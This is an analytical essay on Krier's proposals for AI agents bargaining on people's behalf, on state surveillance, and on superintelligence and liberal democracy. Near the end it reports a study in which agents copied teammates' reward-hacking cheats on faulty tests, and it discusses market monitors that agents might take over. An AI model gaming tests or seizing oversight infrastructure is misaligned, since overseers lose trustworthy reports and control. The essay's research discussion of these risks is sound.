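A ban relies on fear of punishment, which won't deter someone prepared to die in his own attack. The state has to find him first, and that may require the surveillance that the joint paper warns about. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people have AI agents and ten of them are trying to make a pathogen. To catch all ten, a monitoring system would have to read everyone's requests, and even if it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 innocent people, about 5,000 of them would become suspects.

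Bullock and colleagues suggest a more limited power, "authorized privacy piercing", which would let the authorities break privacy protections in specific, well-defined circumstances, such as when they have a warrant to read one suspect's agent records. Most people would keep their privacy, but the authorities would need some ground for suspicion, and a careful person acting alone may never give them any. Bullock and colleagues also describe methods for sharing one fact without revealing the rest. A company that makes DNA to order might use them to confirm that it had checked an order for dangerous sequences, without telling the state what else the customer was researching.

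Checks at a few bottlenecks like this would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. The laboratories are another bottleneck. The Cosmos Institute generally prefers local and professional bodies, but it accepts that states have to coordinate on thresholds for dangerous capabilities and on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

The state can rely on bottlenecks to control AI only while they exist. If a few laboratories hold all the dangerous models, it can inspect those laboratories and leave everyone else alone, but if equally capable models run on millions of private machines, it has to watch the machines or accept the risk. The dispersal that Krier sees as a protection against despotism could then become a government's best excuse for surveillance. He says that AI would help a state coordinate quickly and protect its citizens, but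 he doesn't say how much of their lives it would need to monitor.

### Who makes a ruler keep his promises?

A government with such powers might promise to use them only against people making weapons. Krier acknowledges that such a promise is hard to make credible, a difficulty he takes from Acemoglu and calls the "political Coase theorem" problem. Companies can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it, but no higher authority can enforce a sovereign's promises, so rulers can't credibly commit to not abusing their power later. Citizens who expect the ruler to break a bargain may refuse it even if it would benefit everyone.

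Krier relies partly on transparency to limit abuses of state power. If AI agents publicly record how much people value their property, a minister who seizes it will find it harder to hide what he has taken. Krier also wants automated systems to audit public spending and detect regulators who have become too close to the companies they regulate.

This should work quite well against theft and bribery, which depend on concealment. It would be less useful against a ruler who breaks his promise openly and doesn't fear the consequences, or against secret surveillance, which leaves no public price. An audit can show that the ruler has cheated, but someone must still be able to remove him, and to stop him from rewriting the auditing software beforehand.

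*Liberalism Forever* describes a more convincing solution, from another model by Acemoglu and Robinson. A rich elite that fears revolution promises to share its wealth. The poor don't believe it, because they expect the elite to take the money back once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then set taxes themselves, and taking the vote away would require broad consent or a coup.

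A coup also needs people to carry it out, so it is relevant that Krier warned on Marginal Revolution in January 2026 about losing inefficiency as a check. A president who wants to cancel an election today needs officers to close the polling stations and clerks to discard the voter registers, and some of them will refuse or delay. AI agents might do all of this within hours. Bullock and colleagues count faithful execution as a benefit because agencies would do what the legislature wanted, but whether it is one depends on who gives the orders and what the law allows them to order.

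Krier's scheme for alignment suggests that a government's AI agents should refuse unlawful orders, just as a citizen's should. Such refusals would replace some of the protection that reluctant officials used to give, as long as the ruler couldn't first change the law or retrain the agents. In the post, Krier worries about populists who would hand out vetoes everywhere and about political operators who think their goal justifies any means. He also sees an opportunity, because although a local councillor may soon have a thousand agents, residents will have better tools for holding him to account.

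### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy anyway?

Some advocates of a pause in AI development think none of these safeguards would survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They argue that liberal democracy depends on nobody being able to defeat everyone else, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could, even if the system was perfectly aligned and a democracy had built it. If the head of a defence agency's AI programme refused to hand over a system that could defeat the army, neither a law passed by the legislature nor troops sent by the president would help. Any liberties that remained would depend on the controller's goodwill.

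On this argument, there are two ways to avoid that outcome. Progress could be slow enough, and access wide enough, that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence could protect liberal democracy and refuse orders to end it. It would then have to refuse attempts to change that part of its design too. This would be a liberal form of value lock-in, because any mistake in how its makers had defined liberal democracy would be permanent.

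*Liberalism Forever* questions whether anyone could gain such control. No institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. Several laboratories in rival countries are also competing, and military superiority doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

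These reasons to doubt that dictatorship is the default are weaker than they look. An occupying army fails largely because it needs local officials, police and workers to cooperate, and Krier explains in his January post why a ruler with capable AI might need much less cooperation. The record of past institutions isn't enough to establish what would happen after that.

The pessimists' argument does not support a government monopoly on AI laboratories, because a monopoly would remove the rivals most likely to restrain the leader. Krier could therefore accept the pessimists' premises and still oppose one. But he would then need progress to be slow enough for rivals to keep up. Ensuring that might take an international treaty with inspectors in every large data centre, which is much more central control than his essay describes.

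## Could bargaining between AI agents replace central decisions?

Krier leaves to the state the decisions that nobody can bargain over, such as whether someone may make a pathogen. For most everyday conflicts he proposes Coasean bargaining, in which AI agents negotiate private deals of the kind Coase described. He told Benzell and Fradkin that it is "a big assumption" that agents could do this at scale for very little money. The harder problem for his scheme is that even bargaining that costs nothing can fail when people have a reason to hide what they would accept.

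### A truck on a residential street

Krier's main example is a delivery truck whose shortest route runs past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent has learned from many conversations how much they dislike diesel fumes, and it uses this to set a price for entering the street. The truck's agent reads the price and decides whether to pay, haggle or take another route. If the two sides agree, the money can go into escrow, an account that neither side controls, until software confirms that both have kept the bargain. Krier expects escrow and reputation scores to settle most cases that would otherwise need a court.

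To take invented figures, suppose the shortcut saves the truck $6, and each of the ten households on the street would accept the fumes for 40 cents. Together they need $4, so a deal creates a gain of $2. If finding the households, agreeing terms and collecting the money costs $5, the deal won't happen, and the council will either ban trucks or let them all through. If agents can do this work for 10 cents, the truck takes the shortcut and $1.90 of the gain remains. A truck that would save only $3 takes the longer route, a distinction that no single rule for all trucks could make.

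AI agents can already do some of this bargaining. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had agents trade personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who then exchanged the goods. The agents agreed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval. Their only information about each user came from an interview of less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

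### When one household asks for too much

The truck deal depends on every household giving its real price. A household that guesses how much the truck saves could ask for $2.40 instead of 40 cents. The other nine need $3.60 in total, so the deal would still go through, and that household would take the whole gain. If two households try this, the total rises to $8, which is more than the truck saves, so the truck goes round.

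Krier's remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that a household that exaggerates its minimum can only make the deal fail, because exaggerating doesn't increase its payment.

This works well on a street where everyone minds the fumes equally. But suppose nine households need 40 cents each and the family with the asthmatic child needs $2. The total is $5.60, so a deal is still worth making. A common price would have to be $2 to satisfy everyone. That comes to $20, more than three times what the truck saves, so the club would turn down a deal that could have left everyone better off.

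The common price doesn't entirely remove the temptation to exaggerate either, because the household that enters the highest figure sets the price for everyone. If all ten households really need 40 cents and one enters 55, they all receive 55 cents and the truck still saves money.

The club could remove any gain from lying by paying each household the most it could have asked for without losing the deal. A household's own figure would then no longer affect the size of its payment. On the mixed street, each of the nine would get 80 cents and the family would get $2.40. These payments add up to $9.60, but the truck will pay at most $6, so somebody else would have to provide the other $3.60.

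The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups in which everyone must agree. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of the group approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In a large group, one household's figure hardly affects whether the deal happens, so each can ask for nearly as much as the most reluctant household would.

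In Krier's other main example, which fits that description closely, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. Faster agents don't remove this obstacle, because the theorem holds even when negotiation costs nothing.

Agents could help if they could prove that they were reporting their users' real prices. But Krier wants each agent to be a "tireless, personal advocate", and a good advocate doesn't start by revealing the least her client would accept. The law could require agents to be candid, but that would itself be an important central rule. The club might also compare neighbours' figures. Mailath and Postlewaite assume that one person's valuation is no guide to another's, but people on the same street breathe the same fumes, so their valuations may be related. However, this comparison would cast the most suspicion on a household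 with an asthmatic child, which would have a good reason for reporting an unusually high figure.

Agreement would be much easier if it didn't have to be unanimous. Nine households could outvote the family and accept 55 cents each, and the truck would go through. The family would then have to live with the fumes for about a quarter of the compensation it needed.

### Taxing the price that people name

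Krier's second remedy for people who name absurd prices is a tax in the style of the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners declare what their property is worth to them and regularly pay a percentage of that figure. Suppose the owner of a $400,000 house declares $10 million to block the building. At a tax of 1 per cent a year, he owes $100,000 instead of $4,000. In the usual version of the tax, anyone may also buy the property at the declared price, so declaring too little is also risky.

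The tax makes bluffing expensive, but it also charges people whose high price is sincere. The family with the asthmatic child would pay more than its neighbours to protect the same air. The rate is also hard to set, because an owner does best to state his true price only when the tax rate roughly equals the chance that somebody would buy at that price. If that chance is 5 per cent a year, he gains by overstating his price when the tax is 1 per cent and by understating it when the tax is 10 per cent. Whoever sets the rate therefore needs to know the demand for each property, which is the kind of local knowledge Krier thinks planners lack.

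He would also make residents who veto a project compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as those who would have lived in the new flats. Agents could calculate that loss and represent people who don't yet know they are losing anything. This is a good answer to homeowners who block everything, but it takes away much of residents' right to refuse a project, because they would have to pay to use it.

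Some bargains fail because each party gains by breaking them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce what those workers can spend. If there are ten similar firms, one that automates keeps all its cost savings, while its rivals bear about nine-tenths of the lost sales. Each firm would therefore automate too much whatever the others did, and negotiation wouldn't change that incentive even if it cost nothing. A contract binding all ten could help, but each firm would prefer to stay out while the other nine signed.

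### Who owns the street to begin with?

In the truck example, the households can charge for entry because they own a right to keep fumes out. On most public roads today, a truck can drive through without asking anyone. If that stayed the rule, the truck would still come, just as the noisy party went ahead in either case, but the households would get no compensation for the fumes.

Krier says that deciding who starts with a right is a constitutional choice. Under his rule of beginning with existing law and revising it democratically, the law would have to change before any household's agent could send a bill in the truck example. He gave Benzell and Fradkin a neater case, in which an 11 pm curfew stays but becomes the time when the right changes hands. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet has to pay the party's host, and after 11 the host has to pay the neighbour.

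People's wealth also affects the price they put on a nuisance. If households on a rich street ask for $2 each to accept truck traffic and those on a poor street ask for 40 cents, trucks will use the poor street even if the fumes do equal harm there. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell a right to pollute cheaply because he needs cash, but replies that the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name one price. That would stop a factory from dealing with residents one at a time, but it wouldn't make them less poor, and the factory could still go to another district where residents asked for less.

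Krier would settle disputes over community values, such as neighbourhood character, by equal votes instead of payment. Yet he lets money decide the case of the ugly building, which is his example of a dispute over neighbourhood character. Somebody has to choose which disputes go to a vote, and the developer and the residents will rarely agree on that choice.

Some people may have better agents than others. Krier expects the differences to be small, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In two of its four trial markets, Anthropic secretly gave some employees its strongest model at the time and others its smallest. On average, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 through the stronger model and $38 through the weaker one. People rated the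 deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

The test involved colleagues trading spare belongings, and Krier may be right that the advantage of a stronger agent will shrink as all agents improve. But he relies on users to abandon agents that serve them badly, and the employees with weaker agents didn't notice they were doing worse. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested agents that wrote their own contracts and found that they performed poorly when the parties' positions were unequal.

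Krier's remedy is agent vouchers. Governments or charities would pay for a basic agent, with generous credits for voting, health care and education but none for parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so no official would have to decide which needs were essential. Either scheme would be much better than leaving poor people without an agent, but neither would give a tenant an agent as good as her landlord's.

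### Gains and new frictions

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is the most careful economic account of such markets. They expect agents to compare far more options than people can and to resist the tricks that sell customers unsuitable phone contracts. Agents could also make better matching systems practical. Every job applicant could submit a ranking of thousands of employers, which no person has time to compile but an agent could. An agent could also ask employers about maternity leave without revealing which applicant wanted to know.

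But sellers will respond, and Shahidi and colleagues think they may make their prices harder to compare as buyers' agents get better at comparing them. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but that largely hasn't happened. Shahidi and colleagues also distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on that platform but still steer its user towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he liked the distinction and wasn't sure people would own all their agents, although his scheme needs agents that are loyal to their users.

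Some frictions are useful, as a reader of Krier's essay pointed out on the Cosmos Institute's site. Applicants show an employer that they are serious by making the effort to write an application. Employers lose that information when an agent can send a tailored letter to every employer in the city. Similarly, if agents can file thousands of objections to a building, a planning committee might no longer be able to tell which residents care enough to give up an evening to object.

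Krier's prices could replace some of these lost signals, since a person who pays to object presumably means it. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect platforms to start charging for posts and messages. But a $20 fee is a much smaller burden for a rich resident than for a poor one, while going out on a wet evening is unpleasant for both. Shahidi and colleagues treat whether people will be better off overall as an open empirical question.

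### Can agents build their own market?

Imas and Krishnan, writing in Alex Imas's newsletter, tested whether AI agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. An agent that had apples and wanted chickens had to find a chicken owner who wanted apples, or work out a chain of swaps. Small groups of agents managed this, but with eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded.

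A central planner did only slightly better. Letting the agents issue IOUs helped a little, but the IOUs never became money, even though the models could explain in conversation why money would make sense. When Imas and Krishnan added money and an exchange for bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted, and the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

The success of the exchange supports Krier's faith in prices. The planner's failure is weaker evidence for him, because an ordinary program with a full list of who held and wanted what could have matched all the agents. Newer models may also barter better. The agents didn't invent the institution they needed, and the experimenters had to supply it, which is more awkward for someone who believes in order from below. The agents were also trading private goods, for which markets tend to work better as they grow.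 The truck's street and the developer's neighbourhood are shared, so a larger group makes unanimous agreement harder.

Agents may also need contracts that nobody can reopen. Suppose a bakery builds a quiet loading bay because the residents have agreed to early deliveries. Once it has spent the money, the residents' agents can threaten to withdraw and demand more, which economists call hold-up. In a simple contracting game between two AI agents, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that an option open to renegotiation didn't protect the investor, although it had encouraged investment among people. A suitably priced option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game. Krier accepts that constant renegotiation would destroy the incentive to invest, and he expects agents to put a price on stability,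 but someone would still have to enforce their contracts.

### Safety among millions of agents

Krier counts a large population of agents as a protection, but it also has dangers, which he and four Google DeepMind colleagues examine in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of individually limited agents. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a report none could have produced alone. If enough abilities combine in this way, the group may become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, since developers mostly test one system at a time.

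Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. The first is the design of the market, which would connect to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit before doing risky work. Automatic brakes would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to shut it down. The third is monitoring by people and automated systems, and the fourth is outside rules on liability, insurance and monopoly.

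Several of these measures are hard to reconcile with Krier's solo essay. His truck pays its fee in a split second, but Tomašev and colleagues want people to check transactions before they affect the real world, and admit that there may be too many to check. They also suggest small taxes on exchanges between agents to prevent spam, which would restore some of the transaction costs that Krier wants to remove. They would also charge agents that harm others, for example by filling a shared database with repetitive text. This is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, and Coase developed his argument about bargaining partly as a criticism of Pigou's approach. The monitors would also look for groups of agents fixing prices, and would need a way to distinguish a cartel from a residents' bargaining club.

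Checking each agent separately wouldn't be enough, because agents can copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied programming tasks where agents could cheat to pass a faulty test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, although one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time.

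Somebody therefore has to watch the whole market and be able to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this requires some central infrastructure, and that powerful people or the AI agents themselves could take control of it. The danger would grow as Krier's scheme succeeded. If people relied on agents for housing, work and dealings with the council, whoever controlled the register of identities could shut a person out of all three by cancelling one entry.
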